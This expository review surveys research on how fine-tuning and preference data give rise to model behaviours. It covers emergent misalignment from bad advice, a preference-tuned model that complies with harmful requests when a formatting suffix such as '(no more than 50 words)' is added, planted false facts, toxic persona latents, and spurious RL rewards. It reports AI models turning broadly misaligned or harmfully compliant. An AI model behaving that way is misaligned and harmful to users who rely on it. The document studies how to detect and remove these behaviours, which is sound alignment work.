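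Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples could make the model much more evil than training on all of them. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report a score of about 1% with the full dataset and about 10% with the selected examples. Since the full dataset included those examples, the others must have suppressed the behaviour. The harmless half is the most likely cause, although weaker harmful examples may also have diluted the effect.

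Preference data can contain opposing lessons that nobody put there deliberately. Goodfire found a case in OLMo 2 7B, which refused after SFT to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After preference tuning, the model still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". Goodfire collected 120 such requests, each harmful and ending with a formatting instruction, from a public dataset of real conversations and sampled 100 responses to each.

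In the highest-ranked preference pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected response refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response refused and the rejected response complied. The developers had generated the pairs automatically. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the accepted response, and the rejected response was chosen at random from the rest. This procedure doesn't ensure that the dataset treats refusals consistently.

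Goodfire retrained the model after three changes to the 378,000 pairs.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap the accepted and rejected labels | 78% |
| Remove every pair involving any of four source models | 84% |

Swapping labels does more than deleting pairs because it reverses what they teach. For one pair, the DPO loss is

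$$L = -\ln \sigma(\beta d)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $d$ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. Swapping the labels changes $d$ to $-d$. At the start of training $d=0$, so the swapped pair pushes the model exactly as hard as the original pair did, but in the opposite direction. Deletion takes away a push towards compliance, while swapping also adds an equal push towards refusal. The initial effect is therefore twice as large. The final effect couldn't be, since twice 63% is more than 100%, but swapping left 22% of the behaviour where deletion had left 37%.

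Swapping slightly lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test, while deletion had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction-following. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The 84% reduction is harder to compare with the others because it probably involved removing far more data. If the 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include a response from at least one of any four, compared with the 8% that Goodfire deleted by rank. The reduction is also weak evidence that those four models caused the problem. Goodfire chose the models with the largest share of their accepted responses among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, and each ranking method led to a different four.

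Opposing data may also explain a result with planted false facts. Jiao and colleagues took factual questions that had 20 different correct answers among them and split the training examples for each answer in half. In one half, they always replaced the correct answer with the same wrong one, such as "Google" for "Microsoft". On new questions, models trained on these data gave the planted wrong answer 9% to 44% of the time, compared with about 2% or less for models trained without them.

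Next, they selected the test questions to which a model had given the planted answer in all five of its attempts. They removed the ten highest-ranked training examples for each altered answer and retrained. On the selected questions, the planted answers fell from 100% to the following rates:

| Ranking method | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 18% | 22% | 27% |
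| Gradient similarity | 13% | 10% | 1% |
| LESS, another gradient-based method | 12% | 15% | 23% |

The initial 100% exaggerates the drop. Jiao and colleagues picked questions on which one model had always given the planted answer, and another model trained on exactly the same data would probably give it less often. They didn't include a random deletion, which would have shown how much of the drop comes from this selection. The selection affected all the ranking methods, so the differences between them are more informative.

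The large effect of gradient similarity on the 8B model is still surprising, because the dataset had roughly 60 false examples per altered answer on average, and the researchers removed only ten examples. But it also had about as many true examples, which taught the opposite. A simple model of such a contest is

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} = a\,(m-k)$$

where $r$ is the rate of false answers, $m$ and $k$ are the numbers of false and true examples, and $a$ is the strength of each example. With 60 of each, $r$ is 50%. If $a=0.3$, deleting ten false examples lowers it to 5%. Deleting ten at random would remove about five from each side and leave the rate at 50%. In a contest this close, a small targeted deletion can have a large effect even though most of the false examples remain. Neither Jiao and colleagues nor Goodfire tested this explanation, but it fits both experiments.

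### How much of the supply has to go?

Without opposing data, the natural explanation for a successful removal is that it deleted most of the examples that could have produced the behaviour. The career-advice experiment fits this explanation, since deleting 20% left many such examples and had a small effect. The explanation also fits one result from Rosser and Lee's control experiment on emergent misalignment, in which the behaviour disappeared after a judge removed 97% of the bad examples. It fits less well with their results for two other methods, which each removed about 70% but left different misalignment rates, 6% and 12%.

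A planted habit has a known source, so it's easier to remove all the examples that teach it. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes adding goblins to some responses in a preference dataset. The trained model then brought up goblins in about half of its responses, including in unrelated contexts. Goodfire could trace the habit to the altered data and remove it by changing the data or the training process. The model also learned from the original dataset to give users links to web pages that didn't exist, and the same approach only partly reduced this habit. Many different pairs may reward an answer for looking well sourced, in which case there's no small set to remove.

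Coverage can also differ between two behaviours in one dataset. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. Deleting 95% of the data therefore removed most of the increase in evil and none of the improvement in following instructions, though some of the difference in evil may come from the smaller amount of training.

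The researchers avoided the newer Qwen2.5 for this experiment because its base model already followed instructions well, probably thanks to extra mid-training, so fine-tuning would have added less.

The number of obviously bad examples removed is a poor measure of coverage. Paulo and colleagues also trained on an equal mixture of good and bad career advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while EK-FAC scored 0.9171. Although EK-FAC's top-ranked fifth contained fewer bad examples than WildGuard's, removing it reduced misalignment slightly more because it contained more of the examples that mattered most.

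Jiao and colleagues found an even larger mismatch with true facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, keyword search ranked 87% of the examples supporting a fact in its top 50, compared with only 4% for LESS. But when they retrained the model without the top ten examples from each ranking, it answered 39% of the questions correctly after the keyword-search removals and 29% after the LESS removals. The model seems to have relied partly on examples that didn't state the fact.

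Even with a perfect ranking, removal can stop too early. In a test of unsafe behaviour, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones. For both one-billion-parameter models, LESS ranked every unsafe example from one source above all the harmless ones. After retraining without the top 30 examples, the models still gave unsafe answers to 42% and 47% of the test prompts. Some unsafe examples may have remained in the data, or the models may have given unsafe answers even without them.

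Coverage therefore has to include every example that could produce the behaviour, even those that don't resemble it. This could make the explanation true by definition, because whenever the behaviour survives, one can say that the deletion missed some substitutes. The explanation can be tested only when researchers can identify the substitutes independently, for example because they planted them or because training on them alone produces the behaviour. If the explanation is right, deleting more of these substitutes should have little effect at first and a large effect when few are left.

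### Removable behaviours can be latent

A successful removal shows that the deleted examples mattered, given the starting model and the rest of the data. They may have taught the behaviour or only elicited it.

In Goodfire's experiment, removing 8% of the preference data prevented most of the model's compliance with harmful requests that included formatting instructions, although there was little sign that the data had taught the model to comply. Before preference tuning, the model refused these requests, but it complied with many of them when the researchers steered it by adding their activation direction to its internal activations as it generated an answer. Steering changes none of the model's weights, so the model already had the ability to comply. It also already had some sensitivity to the formatting instruction, since with the same steering it still refused nearly all of the same requests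 without one. Preference tuning therefore seems mainly to have made a latent behaviour appear by default.

Emergent misalignment may be elicitation as well. OLMo occasionally gave misaligned answers before Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned it, and a few hundred examples of bad career advice were enough to make such answers common. Those examples don't cover burning oil or electrical sockets, so the model's answers on those topics must draw on earlier training. One account is that the bad advice strengthens a harmful persona that the model learned in pretraining. If so, deleting the most influential examples weakens the signal that brings out the persona, but the starting model still contains it.

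Training on the false facts more plausibly counts as teaching, because models trained without them almost never gave the planted answers. But its effect still depended on what the models had already learned. One training example listed Canada as the country where caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created. On a new question, a model answered that Pietro Ferrero, the Italian confectioner, had died in Canada. To replace Italy with Canada, the model presumably had to associate Ferrero with Italy already. Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned the most facts beforehand, also gave the planted answers most often.

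## Why did filtering fail for ordinary assistant behaviours in OLMo 3?

Most of the deletions described so far weakened a harmful behaviour or a planted one. In a July 2026 study, Rosser and Lee tried the same approach on ordinary habits of a chat assistant, such as presenting both sides of a question. They expected that deleting 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning data would remove a habit. For six of the seven behaviours they tested, deleting the highest-ranked examples generally worked no better than deleting random ones.

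### A cheap copy of OLMo 3's fine-tuning

The experiments started with the OLMo 3 7B checkpoint saved after mid-training. Ai2 had trained that same checkpoint to handle longer texts, then run SFT on about 2.27 million examples that teach the model to reason at length before it answers, producing the published model Think-SFT. Repeating that SFT run for every deletion would have taken far too much compute, so Rosser and Lee dropped all examples longer than 8,192 tokens, drew a 1% sample that kept each category of data in proportion, and trained a rank-64 adapter on the sample.

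This small copy learned Think-SFT's format well, marking the end of its reasoning and then answering. It did this cleanly in 98% of its responses, compared with 35% for the mid-trained model and nearly all for the published Think-SFT. But the copy was a much weaker assistant than Think-SFT. A judge rated whether each response was a usable answer from an assistant, and 49% of the copy's responses got a positive score, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for Think-SFT.

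The seven behaviours are ones on which the mid-trained and fine-tuned models differed.

| Behaviour | What the grader looked for |
|---|---|
| Bold formatting | Bold text and other structured formatting |
| Both sides | "On the one hand… but on the other hand…" |
| Ethical frameworks | References to theories such as utilitarianism |
| Liberal lean | More politically liberal answers |
| China-friendly | Answers closer to the Chinese Communist Party's line |
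| Validate feelings | Telling users that their feelings are valid |
| Refuse and redirect | Declining a potentially harmful request and steering the user elsewhere |

The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at first gave the mid-trained model lower scores for going off topic. Rosser and Lee changed its instructions so that it would ignore this, but the problem is hard to remove entirely. A model that goes off topic after two sentences has little chance to present both sides of an issue, even if it would otherwise tend to.

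### Ranked deletion against random deletion

The two deletions removed 2,500 and 6,250 of the 25,000 examples. When 2,500 were removed, none of the rankings lowered any behaviour except refusal by more than a random deletion did, and many did worse than random. The results were much the same when 6,250 were removed.

Filtering appeared to work only for mentions of ethical frameworks, which became much less frequent when the model was retrained without the examples that the probe ranked highest for that behaviour. However, the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours, so the training run had apparently failed to produce an assistant at all. Someone who measured only ethical frameworks would have mistaken this failure for evidence that the probe worked.

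For one behaviour, both-sides framing, Rosser and Lee also measured the effect of deleting more and more of the examples that the language-model judge ranked highest. The behaviour declined as the dataset shrank, but it declined just as fast when they deleted examples at random. This is the expected result if the behaviour depends on the amount of fine-tuning rather than on which examples are used.

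A single comparison could have missed a modest advantage of filtering over random deletion. Assuming individual grades have a standard deviation of 3 points on the scale from −5 to 5, the difference between two models' averages over 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.4, so an advantage of half a point would be hard to see. But that advantage should still have appeared as a consistent lead across several methods and behaviours, and it didn't.

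The result for validated feelings is the hardest to believe. Only about 50 documents pair "valid" with a word like "feelings", and about 300 contain the word "feeling" at all. Deleting 2,500 documents could have removed all of them, yet the phrase became no rarer.

### Did the attribution methods work at all?

Filtering may have failed because the methods couldn't find the examples responsible for the behaviours. To check, Rosser and Lee built a dataset in which the responsible examples were known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, half of the data, and retrained the model. GPT-4o then judged 100 answers to each of eight questions.

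| Method of removal | Bad examples left | Harmless examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 1,942 | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 0 | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge, the probe and the activation method clearly passed, because deleting the examples they picked reduced misalignment far more than deleting random ones. These methods can therefore find responsible examples, and retraining can reveal the effect of deleting them. The judge's instructions differed from those in the main experiment only in the description of the behaviour.

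Rosser and Lee included EK-FAC as the best influence estimate they could reasonably run, but it came close to failing. It beat random deletion by only 1.8 percentage points, about one standard error even if all 800 answers were independent. Its failure on the assistant habits is therefore weak evidence about those habits. However, Paulo and colleagues found that EK-FAC did slightly better than a harmfulness classifier in their own bad-advice experiment.

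Even for the methods that passed, the control was easier than the main experiment because it deleted half of the data rather than a tenth or a quarter. Even with a perfect ranking, deleting only a tenth of the control dataset would remove 1,200 bad examples and leave 4,800. When Paulo and colleagues deleted the most influential fifth of their bad career advice, eight-ninths of the misalignment remained. A control run at the 10% level might therefore well have looked like a failure too, even if nothing was wrong with the ranking.

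The control also has only one source of the behaviour, the bad advice. Once that is removed, the remaining conversations don't cause misalignment. Passing the control shows that a method can recognise bad advice among ordinary conversations, but not that removing the most obvious examples of a habit will prevent that habit when the rest of the data can also produce it.

### Programming problems that change political answers

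To see which behaviours the rest of the data could produce, Rosser and Lee trained new adapters on the mid-trained model using narrow slices of the SFT data, either coding problems alone or reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared. A model trained only on coding problems gave more liberal answers to political questions and more often presented both sides. Bold text and validation of users' feelings were less prominent than after training on the full mixture, and refusal didn't increase.

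The coding problems are thus enough to produce several habits that have no visible connection to code, which largely explains why the deletions failed. In Ai2's full SFT dataset, about 30% of the examples are coding problems and 42% are mathematics and science. Deleting a quarter of the dataset can't remove all the code, even if a method ranks every coding problem at the top. The judge was unlikely to rank them there because it was instructed to score most standard coding answers 0. That rule is sensible for finding examples that resemble a behaviour, but here it helped keep examples that could produce the behaviour in the dataset.

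Refusal comes from a much narrower set of data. Three collections of safety prompts make up about 4% of the full dataset, which would be roughly 1,000 examples in a sample of 25,000. Deleting 2,500 examples can remove all of them, and code examples don't substitute for them. The judge and the probe removed refusal most effectively, and the probe took much less compute to run.

Rosser and Lee also tested whether adding data would restore refusal. They took the quarter of the data that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal and added it to the coding problems. Refusal returned, at a higher level than in the model trained without the top-ranked tenth. A quarter of the dataset contains many examples besides refusals, so adding back a random quarter would be a useful comparison. Still, removing top-ranked examples from the full mixture weakened refusal and adding them to the coding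 problems produced it, which is good evidence that they cause it.

Results on a sibling model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, are consistent with this. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that the model's safety-related values increased during SFT, then decreased during preference tuning.

### The dispute over bold text

Finding bold formatting in training data doesn't require an attribution method, because a simple search can find the double asterisks around each bold passage. Rosser and Lee removed the asterisks from the training documents, left the words unchanged, and retrained the model, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall.

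This result is more surprising than a failed deletion. Removing the asterisks from a document not only removes an example of bold, as deleting the document would, but also trains the model to write the same sentence plainly. If every training response is plain, one would expect thousands of examples to each make the model slightly less likely to use bold.

A reader of the study attempted a quick replication with Claude and found, contrary to the study, that stripping bold from the right data did reduce the model's use of it. The reader understood the original experiment to have changed only the coding data, whereas Rosser and Lee describe stripping every pair of asterisks in the training data. If only the coding data had changed, the model would still have learned to use bold from the ordinary conversations, which would largely explain why filtering failed.

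The reader also found more bold before fine-tuning than the original experiment had. In the original, bold appeared in 29% of answers before fine-tuning and 96% after. The reader measured 69% before fine-tuning, using the chat template, the standard layout that separates a user's message from the assistant's reply. If that figure is right, the model already had most of the habit and needed only a prompt formatted as a chat to show it. The replication therefore weakens the claim that changing the data has no effect on bold, but strengthens the claim that the model had the habit before SFT. The reader used different questions, warned that the replication could be subtly wrong, and asked for the original code so that others could check.

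### What the model could do before fine-tuning

If SFT mainly makes the model stay in the role of an assistant, the mid-trained model should show the same habits whenever it is in that role. Rosser and Lee tested this in two ways. They started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening in its own responses. Separately, they kept only the responses that the judge had rated as usable assistant answers.

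Both changes generally moved the mid-trained model's scores towards those of the fine-tuned copy, and for some behaviours they closed the gap. A clear gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the three behaviours that code-only training had brought out weakly or not at all. The opening "Okay, " had no effect on refusal.

The comparison of usable answers is based on very little data. The mid-trained model gave only about 100 responses per behaviour, and between 4% and 30% of them passed, depending on the behaviour. The behaviour with the lowest pass rate therefore had only about four usable answers.

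In another test, which gave the model a longer opening, Rosser and Lee cut off Think-SFT responses just before a behaviour appeared and had both Think-SFT and the mid-trained model continue from there. The mid-trained model continued in much the same way as Think-SFT for most behaviours, except validating feelings and refusing.

A successful continuation is weaker evidence about a model's habits than a failed one. Once an answer has set out one side of an argument, almost any language model is likely to give the other side next, so the opening may explain much of the success. A model that doesn't validate someone's feelings, even after an opening that led another model to do so, more plausibly lacks the habit.

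| Behaviour | Ranked deletion beats random? | Training on code alone | Gap after starting with "Okay, " or keeping usable answers | Mid-trained model continues the opening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, ethical frameworks, liberal lean, China-friendly | No | Appears | Small or none | Yes |
| Bold formatting | No | Appears, less strongly | Remains | Yes |
| Validate feelings | No | Appears, less strongly | Remains | Much less than Think-SFT |
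| Refuse and redirect | Yes | Does not increase | Remains | Much less than Think-SFT |

### Starting before mid-training

The mid-trained model is poorly suited to studying the effects of SFT because it had already been trained on a good deal of similar data. Of the 100 billion tokens in the mid-training mix, 1.1 billion came from the SFT data of Tülu 3, an earlier recipe for training assistants. Ai2 took many of OLMo 3's SFT prompts from the same collection. About 8 billion more tokens were worked reasoning, some of it from QwQ, which also generated most of the SFT responses.

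Rosser and Lee therefore repeated parts of the study with a version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training. Only 0.6% of that model's responses scored positively for usability, and starting them with "Okay, " didn't help. After four times as much training as the mid-trained model had needed, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same habits, so those habits don't require mid-training.

Mid-training seems to make the fine-tuning data more interchangeable. Without it, a model trained on one narrow slice lagged further behind a model trained on the full mixture. Rosser and Lee suggest that reasoning traces in mid-training had given the mid-trained model a better-formed assistant persona, which a narrow slice could bring out.

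When the deletions were repeated for both-sides framing and validated feelings, filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially for validated feelings at the 10% level. But the models that scored lower on a behaviour often scored lower as assistants too, so part of the improvement may come from their having learned less overall.

### Taught everywhere, or already there

Rosser and Lee offer two possible explanations for why filtering failed. SFT may teach these behaviours through small contributions from all the data, so that no small set of examples has much effect. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may already have one or more assistant personas with these habits, and SFT on almost any assistant data elicits them.

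The code-only result fits both explanations. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote most of the responses in the SFT data, and their coding answers could carry faint traces of how they answer political questions. Alternatively, learning to answer coding questions as an assistant could lead the model to adopt everything else it associates with assistants.

The mid-trained model showed most of the behaviours without any SFT once it was in the right role, which suggests that SFT elicited these behaviours rather than taught them. This is plausible for OLMo 3 in particular because its mid-training and SFT data overlap. Rosser and Lee also lean towards this explanation but say that confirming it would take further work.

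The explanations can also be combined. One researcher suggested in reply that SFT strengthens a persona, and that the text features that do this are spread across the whole dataset in ways people can't interpret. On this view, the habits are latent, but the signal that elicits them is diffuse. The same researcher asked how anyone could falsify this idea. The concern is fair, because failed deletions alone would never count against it.

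### The puzzle of validated feelings

Rosser and Lee judge that SFT taught two behaviours, refusing and validating feelings. They could filter out refusing but not validating feelings. If the model didn't validate feelings before SFT, and only a few hundred documents mention feelings, deleting the right documents should have worked.

One possibility is that the methods didn't delete the 50 or so documents. Rosser and Lee don't report how many each method removed, and the judge's instructions, which they printed in full, give some reason to doubt that the documents were removed. The judge was told to ignore a document's topic and look for compliance with flawed premises, deference to authority, hedging, uncritical reasoning and a tone that encourages obedience. Comforting a distressed user fits none of these criteria. The description of the target behaviour included the word "valid", but only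 as context, so a kind reply to a grieving user may have received a neutral score.

That wouldn't explain why the probe also failed, since it learned from responses that did and didn't validate feelings. An easy way to settle this would be to use a keyword search to find all 300 documents that contain "feeling", delete them, and retrain. If the model still validated feelings, poor ranking could not be the reason filtering failed.

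The habit of validating feelings might survive filtering because it doesn't depend on a particular phrase. The grading scale gave +3 to answers that validated feelings without using the word "valid". Gentle replies about a failed exam or a difficult boss could teach this without containing any of the search terms. Training on code alone also produced some of the behaviour, so part of it seems to come with the general assistant role. SFT may have strengthened a weak habit that was already there, in which case deleting the examples that teach it directly would leave those that teach it indirectly.

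Filtering worked better without mid-training, which points in the same direction. If mid-training supplied part of the behaviour, every retrained model inherited that part, and removing mid-training would make the behaviour depend more on the SFT examples. This is hard to confirm because general assistant quality also declined without mid-training.

The two tests also examined different models. The continuation test compared the mid-trained model with the published Think-SFT, which was trained on about 100 times as many examples as the small copy. The result suggests that the full run strengthened the habit, although Ai2's training on longer texts also came between the two models. The deletions, however, were tested on the small run, which may have taught less of the habit and mostly elicited what the model had already learned. In "taught but unfilterable", "taught" may therefore describe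 the full run and "unfilterable" the small one.

"Taught" may be slightly too strong a word for refusal as well. OLMo 3's safety prompts come from Tülu 3, and mid-training included Tülu 3 data, so the mid-trained model had probably been trained on refusals already, but it showed no tendency to refuse in these tests.

### How far the result extends

The small training run could bias the result in either direction. In the full dataset, 0.2% is about 4,500 documents, compared with 50 in the small run, and deleting 10% leaves two million examples. If the remaining data can substitute for whatever is missing, filtering should be even harder at that scale. But a longer run is also more likely to teach things the mid-trained model couldn't do, and some of those might depend on identifiable examples, as refusal does. Both guesses are tentative because the copy had a low rate of usable answers.

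The findings also concern only fine-tuning data. One reader objected that the study's title was misleading, and a team member agreed that the work has no bearing on filtering pretraining data, which happens before the model has any assistant persona to elicit.

Filtering has failed in similar ways in other models. Google DeepMind found that dropping the prompts most closely tied to two unwanted behaviours in Gemini had almost no effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer) in four models with one to seven billion parameters. It used influence functions to find the 2.5% of SFT examples that should most encourage abstention and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. Deleting either group had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, even though every run presented the data in the same order. Doubling the weight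 of the examples worked no better.

So the failure isn't limited to OLMo 3 or to the seven behaviours. But abstention is closely related to refusal, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter. A judge and a probe worked best for filtering refusal. The abstention experiment ranked examples with EK-FAC, which had barely beaten random deletion in Rosser and Lee's control, and deleted a quarter as much data as their smaller deletion. Filtering might have worked for abstention with a judge or a probe and a larger deletion.

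## How can different or unrelated data produce the same behaviour?

When Rosser and Lee trained OLMo 3 on programming problems alone, its political answers changed. Several mechanisms could produce results like this. Fine-tuning may shift a model towards a kind of speaker it learned to imitate in pretraining, or may only get it to answer in the right format. In reinforcement learning, even random rewards can strengthen a behaviour the model already has. Text written by another model can pass on that model's traits through patterns no reader would notice.

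### A speaker who would have written the data

Pretraining text has many authors, and a model predicts it better if it infers what kind of person is writing. If developers then fine-tune the model on bad advice about cars, it could learn many separate mistakes about cars, or it could shift towards the kind of speaker who gives bad advice. This shift, called persona selection, makes every training example more likely at once, and the model also takes on the speaker's other traits.

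A toy calculation shows why the subject of the examples may hardly matter. Suppose the model treats its next answer as coming from either a careful or a reckless speaker, with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the careful one. Suppose also that the reckless speaker is three times as likely to give a bad answer. By Bayes' rule, $m$ bad answers change the odds in favour of the reckless speaker from $1/999$ to $3^m/999$, so ten bad answers make them about 59 to 1. Ten bad answers about brakes have the same effect as ten about mortgages or five about each. Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but the example shows how data with no content in common can substitute for each other.

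Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested how varied the substitutes can be. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any one domain made it broadly misaligned, to a similar degree each time, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. Insecure code had a similar but weaker effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers also caused broad misalignment, even though a reward is only a single number per response.

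To find out what the misaligned models had in common, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, or latents, from a large set. Theirs had 2.1 million latents and was trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They took the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on wrong answers and steered the model with each one. They call the latent with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text, it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, regardless of the subject of the training data.

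However, the datasets weren't perfect substitutes. Obviously wrong answers activated latents for sarcasm more strongly, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. Subtly wrong answers activated a latent for understatement. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about gaining control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. So whether two datasets count as producing "the same behaviour" depends partly on how finely the experimenter measures it.

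Different data can also remove the same behaviour. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from a model trained on 6,000 insecure ones, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The toy calculation can't explain this, because the bad examples would still far outnumber the good ones. The order of training must also matter, with recent examples counting for more.

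A direction found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning might only describe the change without having caused it. Steering is one way to address this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes another approach. It extracts persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and compares their effect with that of random directions.

### Can ordinary human text select a bad persona?

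If the personas come from pretraining, some pretraining documents should resemble them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for these documents in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. They then used sparse autoencoders to find latents that controlled the behaviour. Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than any of the fine-tuning had. Choosing latents by their apparent meaning helped, since latents picked at random from those that had shifted most had almost no effect.

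They then ranked a million web pages by how strongly the pages activated 23 of these latents. The top pages included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion posts. For some latents, no single topic made up more than 10% of the top pages. A filter for particular topics would therefore miss much of this material.

But fine-tuning on the pages themselves didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment. The researchers cleaned up pages from the top of the ranking, kept the human author's content and tone, and generated a matching user question for each. They also had GPT-4o mini use the same pages as inspiration for new questions and answers. Gemma 3 27B gave these results:

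| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice written by a model | 35.0% |
| New pairs inspired by top-ranked pages | 10.4% |
| Cleaned-up human text from top-ranked pages | at most 4.6% |
| New pairs inspired by random pages | 4.0% |

The 4.6% overstates the effect of the human text, because about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Pairs based on random pages, the control in the last row, also caused some misalignment, so part of the effect comes from the format or from the way GPT-4o mini writes, but the choice of pages contributed more.

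Wang and colleagues found a similar result with human-written data, including vulnerable code and wrong maths solutions. After they excluded incoherent models, misalignment stayed below 1%, and the toxic persona latent was not very active. Some of these data were already questions and answers, which suggests that this format alone isn't enough to produce misalignment. But a wrong maths solution is usually an honest mistake, so it doesn't suggest a malicious author the way deliberately harmful advice does. Human-written answers that give harmful advice would be a better test.

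Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pairs attach an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. Their ranking can't show that the pages created the persona. They didn't have the models' real pretraining data, so they used a public corpus. The decisive experiment would be to pretrain a model without such pages.

### Learning to answer at all

A narrow dataset can also teach a format, while the rest of the behaviour comes from the starting model. A base model, which has only had pretraining, often continues a request such as "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with another request. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,030 high-quality responses with the instructions deleted. A judge preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained on both instructions and responses 43%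 of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The base model won only 2.4% of its comparisons with the model trained on both.

The responses alone contain nothing about which answer belongs to which instruction, so the model must already have known. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by checking how often

$$p(\text{response}\mid\text{instruction}) > p(\text{response}'\mid\text{instruction})$$

where response′ is a good answer to some other instruction. This held 80% of the time for the base model and 77% for the instruction-tuned one. The base model could match answers to instructions, but it gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either answer.

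The training responses don't even have to suit the instructions the model will later get. Hewitt and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a single task and then gave them instructions for other tasks.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B win rate | OLMo 7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python snippets | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
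| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained on a mixture of these datasets would still follow instructions if either the poems or the recipes were left out. Chess is the exception, because the chess-trained models answered almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is partly because nearly all chess games open in one of a few ways. The other models used the style of their training data mainly for requests that resembled it, although the maths-trained model tended to end even unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number.

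One experiment applied three handwritten rules to the base model's output, without any training. The rules gradually raised the probability of stopping, penalised repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words or symbols. They increased the model's win rate to 24.4%, about the same as fine-tuning on the best narrow dataset. Many kinds of fine-tuning could easily produce changes this simple as a by-product.

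These win rates are well below 43%, so narrow data only partly substitute for a broad set of responses. The study also measured only general answer quality. Rosser and Lee later extended the finding to particular habits by training only on code, although their starting model's mid-training data already included instructions and reasoning traces. Hewitt and colleagues had included an early OLMo model because its developers had not intentionally put instruction data into its pretraining.

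### Rewards that ignore the answer

Reinforcement learning allows a more extreme test, because an experimenter can keep the prompts the same and remove all useful information from the reward. Normally, a model attempts maths problems and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this rule with others and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

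| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

An experimenter who replaced the correct answers with coin tosses would still see almost three-quarters of the improvement. But the same change did little for most Llama and OLMo 2 models, and made some worse.

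Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a habit from pretraining. Spurious rewards help only if they strengthen a habit that improves the model's answers. Before training with these rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. About 61% of these answers were correct, a much higher share than for its answers in plain language. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, while the same opening cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

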